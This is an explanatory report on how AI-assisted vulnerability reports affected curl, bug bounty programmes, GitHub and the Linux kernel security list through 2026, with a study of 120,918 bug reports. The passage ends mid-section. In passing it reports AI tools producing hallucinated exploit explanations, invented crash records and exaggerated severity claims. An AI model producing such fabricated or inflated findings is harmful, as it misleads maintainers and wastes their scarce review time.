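Neither Tong's report nor the November email alone is a fair basis for judging the scanner. Tong sent one serious finding, while the later email contained 45 that mattered far less. Stenberg presumes that AI found the September flaw, but he does not know how much Tong contributed, so it is unclear whether her judgement or the flaw itself explains the difference.

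### A month without reports

On 15 June, after about four months of this pressure, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Customers with paid support contracts would still get full service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract. He expected attackers to keep working while the curl team rested.

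The organisers of the CVE programme objected that its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg replied that somebody else could assign a CVE in an emergency, and in the end nobody needed to. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the pause as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing proposed features and improving the documentation. No company bought a support contract out of concern, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried.

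Stenberg had feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once in August. The first came after 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, and the team confirmed one of them as a low-severity vulnerability. By October, he was again writing about an avalanche of reports. The pause gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce the number of flaws in curl. The risk of delay happened not to matter, but if Tong had found her flaw in early July, the team would not have looked at it for a month.

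### Public triage and a higher bar

Under the public-reporting rule of 26 October, only reports of High and Critical vulnerabilities stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can still ask there. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below High, so the rule applies to nearly all reports. Maintainers label each public report for assessment, then mark it as Medium, Low or no vulnerability. Anyone may argue for a different verdict.

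Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work each report requires, but outsiders can now comment on reports, propose fixes and check advisories. He also wants them to examine fixes before release, because whenever curl publishes a vulnerability, researchers now use AI to search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fix. He would rather hear about these in time to correct them in the same release.

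This gives attackers extra time, which leaves curl's users worse off. Stenberg calls that unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it, so the rule excludes the more serious flaws. Critics also warned that someone might underestimate a High-severity flaw and post it publicly. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

The team considered ignoring vulnerabilities rated Low, but decided against it because, under the CVE programme's appeals process, someone else would assign a CVE to any true vulnerability for which curl refused one. Instead, it raised its standard for accepting reports. Stenberg wants to reject more reports in which an AI has combined curl's options in a sequence that no real application would use, or has triggered a failure that any programmer would notice immediately. This saves work, but it also means that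 curl's confirmation rates in spring and late 2026 are not directly comparable.

### What Stenberg asks of reporters

In the summer Stenberg also published a guide, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, based on the more than one thousand reports curl has received. He does not mind if reporters use AI to find a flaw. But he wants them to write the first paragraph themselves, with a few sentences on the problem and the harm it can do, because a reporter who can't do this does not understand the flaw well enough to report it.

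According to the guide, reporters should first check whether the documentation already describes the behaviour. This check would have removed three of the five Mythos findings. Each report should include a reproducer, the affected versions and, if possible, a fix, even an imperfect one. Someone with several findings should ask the team how it wants to receive them. Reporters should stay available for questions, since the discussion can last weeks or months.

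Reproducers used to be the hard part for a reporter, but Stenberg says producing one now takes "just a prompt or two". A working reproducer still saves the team time, but it no longer shows that the reporter has thought carefully about the flaw. The report's opening paragraph is a better test of that, if reporters write it themselves.

### Why curl cannot ignore the reports

Stenberg no longer calls most AI-assisted reports "slop", because they are usually accurate, though far too long. Opponents of AI often tell him to ignore the "slop", but some of these reports describe real vulnerabilities, and refusing to read them out of dislike for AI would leave curl's users exposed. No law obliges the project to fix its flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so, and several maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

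He says curl may reconsider taking part if OSS Scanner's findings remain as trivial as the first 45. By his own reasoning, withdrawing might not save much work, because other people with similar tools would probably find the same bugs and report them separately.

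## Bug bounty programmes that paused or changed their rules

In the months after curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports, several larger bounty programmes paused, cut their rewards or began to require better evidence. Language models had changed the incentives to submit reports.

### Why mass submission pays

Suppose a report costs the reporter *c* to produce and send, and the programme pays *R* if it accepts the report, which happens with probability *q*. The reporter makes money on average if *q* × *R* is greater than *c*.

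As an illustration, suppose the reward *R* is $500, the low end of the $500 to $7,500 that Google offered in early 2025 for flaws in the code of its most important open-source projects. Without a language model, a plausible report might take ten hours to write. If the reporter values their time at $50 an hour, the cost *c* is also $500, and sending the report makes sense only if they are certain it is right. With a model, Contrast Security's simple scan produced findings for about nine cents each, so suppose *c* is $1 to allow for the minute or so it takes to paste one into a form. The reporter then profits on average if the report has better than a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

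At that rate, the programme has to check 500 reports to find one flaw worth $500. If each report takes an hour, the low end of Aniszczyk and colleagues' range, checking them all takes more than twelve working weeks, and the reporters do none of that work.

Halving the reward would not help much, because reporters would still break even if 1 in 250 reports earned a reward. A $20 deposit, which the programme keeps if it rejects the report, would do far more, raising the break-even point to about 1 in 25. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it would be too much trouble to run. This calculation covers only money. Reporters might also want credit for a CVE or a better reputation score, so ending payments would not remove the whole incentive.

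### Google's warning in March and pause in October

Google launched its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP) in August 2022. It covers software that Google publishes, including the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and its rewards have ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

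In March 2026 Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports", as Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. Some reports gave hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, that hardly mattered for security or were in code that never runs. Google stopped paying for some less important flaws and asked for stronger proof. For certain tiers of project, reporters had to reproduce the problem in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing programs with huge numbers of random inputs, or get a patch accepted by the project. The announcement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) only sets a higher standard of evidence, although the article presents it as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

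On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of "product vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the software itself, to its open-source bug bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google gave no numbers with the statement. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

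The pause covers less than many headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, which let attackers tamper with how software is built and distributed. For example, a leaked password could let an attacker publish a fake release. It is still processing reports that arrived before October, and its separate Cloud programme may accept reports of open-source flaws that affect Google's cloud products. Google also pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

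False reports may not be the only reason Google's reviewers ran short of time. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, described Google as "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models were finding inside and outside the company. Those findings are presumably mostly real, and they also take time to handle.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and other programmes

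The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, pools money from software companies to reward people who find flaws in open-source projects. It has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, but it stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne wrote that "the balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted." Until then, 80% of the money had rewarded discoveries and 20% had supported fixes, and HackerOne wanted to reconsider that structure.

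Unlike Google, HackerOne complained that people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them, which would be a problem even if every report were correct. It did not say that the reports were false. A reporter later asked whether AI-generated reports had contributed to the pause and to earlier cuts in rewards. According to a May 2026 news article reposted by Blizine, HackerOne's spokesperson did not answer directly and said that reward levels adjust automatically to what sponsors contribute.

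Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. Node.js is a volunteer project with no budget for rewards, so it also had to stop paying them. The project said in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it still accepts reports through HackerOne and that its response times and disclosure policy have not changed.

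Among smaller companies, Superthread closed its bug bounty programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one. Splunk lists both as having struggled with automated or low-quality submissions. Google reduced some rewards for flaws in Chrome and Android but expects to pay more in total in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Unlike a project such as Node.js, a company with a large security team can afford to keep paying for reports at lower rates.

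HackerOne has received more reports almost everywhere. Its head of operations, Tony Lee, writes that volume more than doubled after new AI models and tools came out in February 2026. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee says that public programmes have been affected more than private ones, and programmes covering open-source code most of all, because many people run the same tools on the same code and submit the same findings.

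In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said payouts to researchers rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026. With twice as many reports, the average payout per report would have fallen by about 37%. This is a rough estimate, because January came before the surge and payments lag behind reports. It doesn't show whether programmes rejected more reports or paid less for the good ones.

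### More reports where nobody pays

Bounties cannot fully explain the rise in reports, because reports also multiplied on a channel that offers no money. GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects, lets outsiders privately report a vulnerability to a project if its maintainers have turned the feature on. According to FutureCIO's *GitHub delivers private vulnerability reporting at scale*, maintainers had enabled it on more than 180,000 repositories (each holding the code of one project or part of one) by the time GitHub released it to everyone in 2023. They had received just over 1,000 reports during the trial.

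By May 2026 the number of repositories had passed 1.7 million. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) puts the number of private reports at about 550 a week in January and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. In *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, Evans (2026) wrote on 30 November that researchers were using the channel "at record scale".

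GitHub, which can assign CVEs, granted between 91% and 94% of the requests it received throughout the surge, a rate as high as before or higher. This rate doesn't show that the new reports were good, because a project normally requests a CVE after its maintainers have decided that a flaw is real. By then, they have already done the work of rejecting the false reports.

The totals for May give a better but still rough idea. At 3,000 a week, projects received about 13,000 private reports that month, while GitHub received almost 4,000 CVE requests. Fewer than a third of the reports would have led to a request even if every request had begun as a private report, which is unlikely because maintainers also find flaws themselves. Some of the other reports probably described real flaws that maintainers were still fixing or never wanted a CVE for. In a community post, GitHub complained of barely reviewed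 AI-generated reports and of exaggerated ones, but did not say how common either was.

### Why Google's experience looks so different from curl's

Google complained that most submissions were invalid during the same months when curl was receiving almost no fabricated reports. Much of the discrepancy arises because Google and curl count different things. In April 2026, curl confirmed 15–16% of its reports as vulnerabilities, so about five in six were not. Stenberg was still pleased with the reports because more than half described something worth fixing, but a bounty programme that pays only for vulnerabilities could accurately have called most of them invalid.

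Google's invalid reports may be much like curl's. In March they included real mistakes in unreachable code, which curl would have counted as ordinary bugs, but also invented ways to trigger bugs. Google did not say how many there were of each. Its October statement did not mention anything invented, and it covered only automated submissions, whereas curl's figures cover every report.

Payment is the most obvious difference between the two programmes. GitHub and the software company Elastic, which both pay for reports, also complained in 2026 about submissions with no real security impact. But more than twenty other projects saw the same improvement as curl, and the end of curl's bounty cannot explain theirs.

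Google's programme also gives some reason to doubt that money is the main cause. In early 2025, Google paid between about $3,100 and $31,337 for a supply-chain flaw in a flagship project, several times as much as for a product vulnerability. If high rewards were enough to attract bad reports, this category should have attracted the most, yet Google has kept it open, perhaps only because supply-chain flaws are so dangerous. But the type of target probably matters too. Anyone can ask a model to look for suspicious code in a public repository, and it will nearly always find some, while a claim to have found a working password is harder to make up and easier to check.

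The range of software covered may also matter. Curl is a single project with detailed public rules about what counts as a vulnerability. Google's programme covers many projects in four tiers of importance, and some are libraries, which contain code that other programs use. Whether an attacker can reach a mistake in a library often depends on the program that uses it, so a reporter who has read only the library's code can easily misjudge this.

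The public evidence shows that Google's and curl's statements can both be true, but it can't separate the effect of payment from that of the software being tested, because the programmes differ in both. Comparing Node.js's confirmation rates before and after it stopped paying would be a better test, because it kept the same software, reporting website and policy. However, the models were improving at the same time, which could also have affected the rates.

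### Asking for proof and checking reputations

The most common new rule is that reporters must prove their claim. Since May 2026, GitHub's bug bounty programme for flaws in its own products has required a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit the flaw and cause concrete harm, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub also asked reporters to check AI-assisted findings before submitting them and to keep reports short.

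Requiring a working demonstration works best against fabricated reports, because nobody can reproduce an invented crash. It helps less against reports that exaggerate the harm, because their demonstrations do run. GitHub's additional demand for evidence of harm is therefore important, but a person still has to decide whether the harm is real.

HackerOne also lets programmes filter reporters by their record. Node.js announced a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score that is roughly the average number of reputation points a person's reports have earned. A confirmed and fixed vulnerability earns 7 points. HackerOne deducts 5 points for a report closed as "not applicable" and 10 for spam. A report closed as "informative", meaning it was useful but needed no security action, earns 0.

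This scoring heavily penalises people who submit anything a model produces. Someone with one confirmed flaw and 499 "not applicable" reports would average almost −5. To stay above zero, a reporter whose other reports are all closed as "not applicable" needs more than five in twelve reports confirmed. A minimum score also closes the loophole that made curl's bans ineffective, as long as programmes do not exempt new accounts.

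Reporters lose little by overclaiming under the scoring system. If a programme confirms one report in ten and closes the other nine as "informative", the reporter still has a positive average. GitHub has partly addressed this problem. It now closes reports about behaviour on its published list of exclusions as "not applicable", so the reporter loses points.

In July GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Private schemes usually admit only people the company has invited. GitHub's own announcement, *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026), presents the change as a way to give researchers a better experience.

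### Using language models to screen reports

One response to large numbers of AI-written reports is to use AI to check them. Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but the number rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as "informative" or "not applicable", so Elastic built an AI agent to do the more mechanical part of the checking. HackerOne has agents that look for duplicates and urgent cases. Lee says some tasks that took nine manual steps now take one, but he does not say how often the agents are wrong.

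In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell from a report's text if it was valid. They collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, of which programmes had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, but calling every report valid would have been right 86% of the time. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports.

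The researchers then tried to give GPT-5 some of what human reviewers know, using reports of "information disclosure", in which a system reveals something it should keep secret. They sorted the reasons for past rejections into types, such as "public version number" or "intended behaviour". For each new report, their system looked for up to three similar past reports and showed them to the model with their outcomes and any reasons for rejection. In a separate test, they gave the model the programme's list of websites and products in scope.

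| Model and information | Invalid reports caught | Valid reports kept |
|---|---|---|
| *All types of report* | | |
| GPT-5, report only | 28% | 91% |
| DeepSeek, report only | 44% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, an older and smaller model trained on past decisions | 43% | 96% |
| *Information disclosure only* | | |
| GPT-5, report only | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5 with the programme's scope | 33% | 77% |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports | 86% | 89% |
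| GPT-5 with both | 86% | 79% |

Past decisions on reports helped the model greatly, while the scope list made it reject more good reports for little gain. This fits curl's experience that the hard part is knowing what a particular project considers a vulnerability. A project that keeps good records of why it rejected reports may already have what it needs to train or guide a filter.

The value of such a filter depends on how many bad reports arrive. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 15 are genuine vulnerabilities, the same proportion as at curl in April. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 on its own would pass about 14 genuine reports and 62 others. It would pass about 13 genuine reports and 12 others if it could consult similar past reports. In the second case, the maintainers would have only 25 reports to read, but they would miss one or two real vulnerabilities, which could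 be serious.

Results may well be worse in practice. The better method has been tested on only one category, and the public reports include far more valid ones than most projects receive. GPT-5 may also have seen some of these reports during training. Most importantly, the models judged only the text and ran nothing. They could learn that programmes usually reject a certain kind of claim, but they could not check whether a crash had happened. However, GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a newer one might do better from the text alone.

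### What the filters cost newcomers

A minimum reputation score keeps out careless reporters but also people who have never reported anything. Someone who finds a serious flaw by accident while using a program may have no HackerOne record.

Zheng and colleagues found signs that reputation already affects decisions. They compared 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputation scores. Among reports that the researchers' trained RoBERTa model had rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation reporters.

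Programmes may appear to favour reporters with high reputations unfairly, partly because people gain reputation by having reports accepted. Experienced reporters may also be better at choosing which programme to tell. In the paper's main example, two people reported nearly the same weakness to different organisations, and only the one with the higher reputation succeeded. The organisation that declined the other report explained that an attacker could not use the weakness to change anything sensitive. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

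Lee says that HackerOne's routing system uses past records to tell a trusted researcher from "a newly created account backed solely by automated tooling". He says the company also uses these records to find promising newcomers and help them get access to more programmes. This helps people who have already submitted a few good reports, but not someone whose first report nobody reads.

Newcomers, who have usually learned on simple bugs, may also find it harder to earn anything. Sprague expects routine bugs to pay less as automated tools make them easy to find, and thinks people will do better with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards.

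Some experienced researchers want stricter filters. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, said that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports, and that he could not see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that "fail to understand the difference" between him and someone with no credibility. Responding to the wider criticism, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said the company is helping programmes to filter out noise early and bring credible reports forward. The filtering Shah wants would give more weight to a reporter's record, which would make it even harder for an unknown person to have a report considered.

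## Duplicate AI reports on the Linux kernel security list

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the hardware and isolates users and programs from one another. Anyone who finds a vulnerability in it can email the maintainers of the affected code and a small security team, whose mailing list is private. In early 2026, the reports sent to the list shifted from invented flaws to real ones, as they did at curl, but now several people often reported the same flaw.

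### From three reports a week to ten a day

Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer who handles reports on the list, described the growth in reports in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. About two years earlier, the team received two or three reports a week. Over the past year that had risen to around ten a week, and Tarreau attributed the whole increase to AI slop, which would make roughly three in four reports worthless. Since the start of 2026, the team had received five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

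These are round figures from memory. But even at the low end, with five reports a day over a five-day week, the list received two and a half times as many as in the slop period and at least eight times as many as two years earlier.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, complained about worthless reports in an undated post under the username gregkh. He wrote that several times a week he saw "security bugs" from tools that could not parse the C code they were checking, sent by people who had not tested their proposed changes.

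In an email discussion, Tarreau (2026) wrote that the Linux kernel security team was receiving duplicate reports daily, which had never happened before. Tarreau added that the team had received up to three reports of one issue within two days.

### Why reporters could not see the duplicates

Because the list is private, reporters could not see that someone else had already reported the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into the kernel, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a post on 17 May. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes his complaint that people spent all their time forwarding reports to the right maintainers or pointing out that a fix had been public for weeks.

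Secrecy explains only some of this work. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a significant part of reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed, even though any reporter can look up a public fix. The team had to forward reports because the kernel has many parts with separate maintainers, and reporters did not know whom to write to. In April, Tarreau hoped that clearer instructions would spare the team from looking up addresses for 90% of reports.

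One participant in the discussion, Joshua Peisach, asked whether the team could filter out emails written by language models. Tarreau said no, and compared the volume of email to a shower under Niagara Falls. Sometimes the team told reporters to shorten a message and resend it because nobody could read all of it. A filter would presumably have thrown out many correct reports too.

### What counts as a security bug

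Tarreau revised the kernel's reporting guide in stages. In April he specified that every report must contain the exact version affected, a description of the problem, a reproducer and the conditions that trigger it. The team could then refer people who sent incomplete reports to a public page instead of explaining the requirements each time.

In May, Tarreau added a threat model. He explains in it that, by default, the kernel prevents ordinary users from reading each other's protected files and memory, and from changing system settings without an administrator's permission. A bug that breaks one of these protections is a security bug, but one that an attacker can use only after breaking another protection is just a weakness.

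Much of the document lists problems that do not qualify as security bugs. They include actions by the root user, who has full control of the system, bugs in experimental drivers, and most crashes caused by mounting a deliberately corrupted disk image, since the developers assume that an administrator controls the storage. The document also excludes attacks that take far more effort than they are worth, such as building a working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven bytes of leftover memory. Developers still want many of these problems reported as ordinary bugs. Kroah-Hartman welcomed a written definition because he was tired of repeating that the kernel trusts a device once its driver is attached, an explanation for which Tarreau joked that he had needed a keyboard macro.

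The definition can still be disputed. In June a reader, Askar Safin, noticed that under the threat model users are entitled to a "fair share" of the computer's resources, which could let someone report an unfair scheduler as a security bug. Kroah-Hartman told him to use his best judgement, but Stenberg had found AI tools weak at this kind of judgement.

### What an AI-assisted report must contain

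Another addition in May set conditions for people who find bugs with AI. They must keep the report short and put a summary and the critical details first. They must also send it as plain text, because the formatting marks that models often add make an email harder to read and don't stay intact when quoted in replies.

To discourage overclaiming, the guide tells reporters to describe the impact in facts that others can verify, such as that a bug lets any user gain control of the network settings, and to leave out speculation about what might follow. They must also test the reproducer thoroughly. If it fails, or the AI tool can't produce one, they should seriously doubt the report. They should also ask the tool for a fix and test it, since many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it.

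The guide also has a stronger rule, that an issue nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable and so not a security bug. This rule is useful for sorting reports, but it is not literally true. Some flaws depend on rare timing, and a more patient attacker may trigger one that the reporter could not.

Tarreau noticed that AI tools were reading the guide and mostly following it. By September it included instructions requiring the tools to check that the bug is real, write a fix against current code, and list the right recipients for the human to use. These instructions can reach reporters who would never open the guide, as long as their tools read it. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that in November Tarreau was still seeing a fair number of reports from people who clearly had not read the guide. Tarreau suspected that they had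 found the list's address in two other kernel documents, so he removed it from both.

### Torvalds's argument for publication

The most disputed rule of May 2026 requires anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat the bug as public. Tarreau's draft of 3 May did not include this rule, which Torvalds proposed three days later.

Torvalds argued that a private list is only useful for bugs that are still secret. If one person finds a bug with a standard AI tool, others can find it with the same tool, so there is no secret to protect. He made an exception for efforts that need special hardware or the resources of a state. Secrecy also makes a bug harder to fix because fewer developers can see it. He had long thought that security bugs deserved no special treatment, and AI gave him another reason to think so.

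Tarreau thought the argument "only 99.9% true". He had found bugs with such tools himself and knew that success depended a lot on the user's skill and even more on luck, so a reporter who had worked hard might have found something nobody else had. He wanted an exception for such people but did not know how to phrase it, because most reporters believed they had done something exceptional. Under the final rule, reporters must treat a bug as public even when they have valid reasons to think it is still secret.

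Kroah-Hartman added that AI companies feed their models' output back into training, or at least monitor it, so a bug found with their models is no longer known only to the reporter. He gave no evidence that all of them do this, and it can't apply to a model that someone runs on their own computer. In a more convincing test, Tarreau had asked such a local model to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and without any hint it found one that had recently become public. This single case suggests that finding a bug again doesn't necessarily require a leading company's best system.

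### Valsorda's argument that checking is the bottleneck

In an essay of 23 June, Valsorda extends the case to open source generally. He argues that the insight that once earned reporters special treatment is no longer scarce, because maintainers can run a model and get similar findings themselves. Maintainers now struggle to decide which findings are real, and an outsider they have no reason to trust can't do much to help. He thinks reports in a security inbox are about as likely to describe real flaws as a model's raw output, and suggests that projects scan their own code automatically.

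He qualifies the claim that "anyone" can run a good enough model, but expects freely available models to catch up within one to three months. He is also uncomfortable with his conclusion. A few days earlier he had argued that curl's month without reports went too far, but while writing he found he could no longer defend answering reports as the best use of a maintainer's time.

The kernel's experience supports him only in part. Most reports on its list were correct, whereas 92% of the tool warnings that Li and colleagues sampled were false, so the reports seem to have been much more accurate than raw tool output. An outsider who sends a working reproducer and a tested fix has also done some of the checking. In his May post, which Tom's Hardware also covers in *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Torvalds asked reporters who want to add value to write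 a patch as well.

### What publication gives attackers

Torvalds's argument depends on other people finding the same bug about as easily. In early May, Tarreau counted roughly one duplicate a day. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, only 10–20% were duplicates, and most bugs had a single reporter. That is a lot of wasted work, but too little overlap to support the guide's claim that AI-found bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". The real overlap may be larger, since attackers don't report what they find, and other researchers may drop a finding once they see a public fix.

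In the same *Documentation* discussion, Peisach (2026) objected that a bug can be easy to find in theory and still be known to very few people, and that publishing it draws everyone's attention to it. He cited Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw whose details had appeared on GitHub with no patch available. Tarreau rejected his account of that case. He answered that if one model can find a bug, somebody else may already be using it, and that criminals might have had it for weeks or months.

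Valsorda's essay unintentionally strengthens Peisach's objection. Valsorda thinks attackers probably struggle as much as defenders to tell real flaws from false alarms. If so, a public fix can help an attacker whose own model had already reported the bug, because it shows that the finding is real.

The kernel's embargoes were always short, so publishing a report gives up only a limited period of secrecy. Under the rules, developers may hold back a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large rollouts. Publication also gives up secrecy while the fix is being written, but that time should be short if the reporter supplies one.

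Even supporters of publication wanted to keep some things private. Zijlstra (2026), another kernel developer in the discussion, would have allowed public reproducers that only cause a crash and kept full exploits on the private list. Tarreau preferred to withhold all demonstration code, mainly to slow down unskilled attackers, who he thinks do the most damage. The May rules follow Tarreau's preference, so a reporter mentions in public that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Withholding reproducers protects users less as models get better at writing exploits.

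The kernel's rule also depends on how someone found a bug, whereas curl's depends on severity. A critical kernel flaw becomes public if the finder used AI, even though a less serious one found by hand may stay private. Reporters who want an embargo can deny using AI. When curl asked its reporters whether they had used AI, they soon stopped admitting it.

### A warning against ignoring the reports

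Other maintainers responded to the large number of reports by banning AI-generated ones. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) urges developers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, not to do this. He argues that nearly all vulnerability reports now involve AI, so banning AI-generated text amounts to banning vulnerability reports. He wants projects that keep such bans to leave GNOME's development site.

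Catanzaro says most of the reports are pretty good, but they are usually too long and often exaggerate the severity. Although the average report has improved, some still contain invented records of crashes, which he calls "not the norm, but sadly also not uncommon".

He also opposes making people rewrite a model's report in their own words. Someone who finds 100 flaws in a project would need months to do that, and would more likely move on or publish the findings elsewhere. The kernel's rules partly avoid this problem by letting reporters have the tool write the short, plain version. But a concise report from a model does not show that the person sending it understands the bug.

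### The November rewrite and the load since May

Tarreau had disliked that the May guide scattered the choice between public and private reporting across several sections. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 14 further changes that Torvalds merged in November. Reporters now publish the fix and a description of it, but not how to exploit the bug, and send the full report and reproducer privately to the maintainers.

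| | Bug found without AI | Found with AI, May 2026 rules | Found with AI, November 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Private | Public | Private |
| Reproducer | Private | Private, on request | Private, with the report |
| Fix | Public after a short embargo at most | Public at once | Public at once |

This partly answers Peisach, because the public first learns of the bug from a patch. It also lets developers test the patch properly. Several kernel teams run automatic tests on fixes posted to the public lists, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines them, but neither happens when a fix is shared privately.

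First-time reporters must now send one report and wait until someone confirms it is in good shape before sending more. If they don't answer questions within seven days, the team will probably drop the report. Like HackerOne's reputation scores, these rules limit people who submit findings in bulk, but a newcomer can still get a first report read.

Evidence on the load since May is indirect. The Russian news item *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) describes a graph Kroah-Hartman published in August of the CVEs fixed in each kernel release. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 each, 7.0 had more than 1,000, and 7.2 had more than 1,500. These numbers include flaws that developers found themselves, so they do not measure the list's traffic, but they suggest that the number of real flaws being found was still growing over the summer.

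In November Torvalds saw the first sign of improvement. The lead developer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in isolation, had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The same week, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated patches had grown from something he saw weekly to half of what he saw in review. He meant patches of every kind, but the security rules add to the same queue because each AI-found bug now arrives on the public lists as a patch that needs review.

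## A study of 120,918 bug reports in 101 open-source projects

Curl and the Linux kernel are only two projects, and figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far. It examined bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026 to find out which involved AI and how maintainers judged them.

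These were public bug reports, and only some alleged a vulnerability. "Valid" therefore means maintainers confirmed a bug, whether or not it affected security. Curl's confirmation rate of 15–16% counts only vulnerabilities, so it isn't comparable to the share of valid reports here.

### How the researchers chose and labelled the reports

The researchers started with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages. They kept active software projects that had received 500 to 4,000 issues, GitHub's name for entries in a project's public tracker. This excluded quiet projects, as well as very busy ones that would have dominated the results. They chose 100 of the remaining 376 projects at random and added the Linux kernel because it is well known. The results may not apply to a small library with one maintainer.

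The language model GLM 5.3 removed feature requests, questions and other entries from 171,819 records, leaving 120,918 bug reports. It then sorted these by the role AI had played. In an AI-discovered report, AI was the first to notice the problem. In an AI-assisted report, a person ran into the problem and used AI to investigate or describe it. A report counted as suspected if a maintainer thought AI had written it but nobody confirmed this. The rest went into "other", including reports whose authors had used AI without mentioning it.

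GLM followed written definitions that the researchers had developed by reading reports themselves. A second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled the whole collection using the same definitions, and three people settled the cases where the two models' labels differed. They also checked 500 of the reports that GLM had labelled as bug reports and agreed that all 500 were. But for the other labels they looked mainly at cases where the models differed, so a mistake that both models made could have gone uncorrected.

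### AI in reports people would have filed anyway

Only 3,000 of the reports visibly involved AI, but their share grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reports of bugs discovered by AI were very rare before 2026. There were 23 in all of 2025 and 372 in nine months of 2026.

The total number of bug reports in public trackers stayed fairly stable, while weekly reports through GitHub's private channel for vulnerabilities rose more than fivefold between January and May 2026. People seem mostly to have used AI for public reports they would have filed anyway. About 70% of AI-assisted reports came from ordinary use of the software, close to the 66% among other reports. By contrast, about half of the AI-discovered reports came from reading source code, and only 14% from using the program.

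### More complete, but not more often valid

Liu and colleagues checked each report for seven elements, including the affected component, the steps to reproduce the problem, and what the reporter expected to happen. They rated 51% of AI-involved reports (the discovered, assisted and suspected groups together) as highly complete, compared with 34% of the others.

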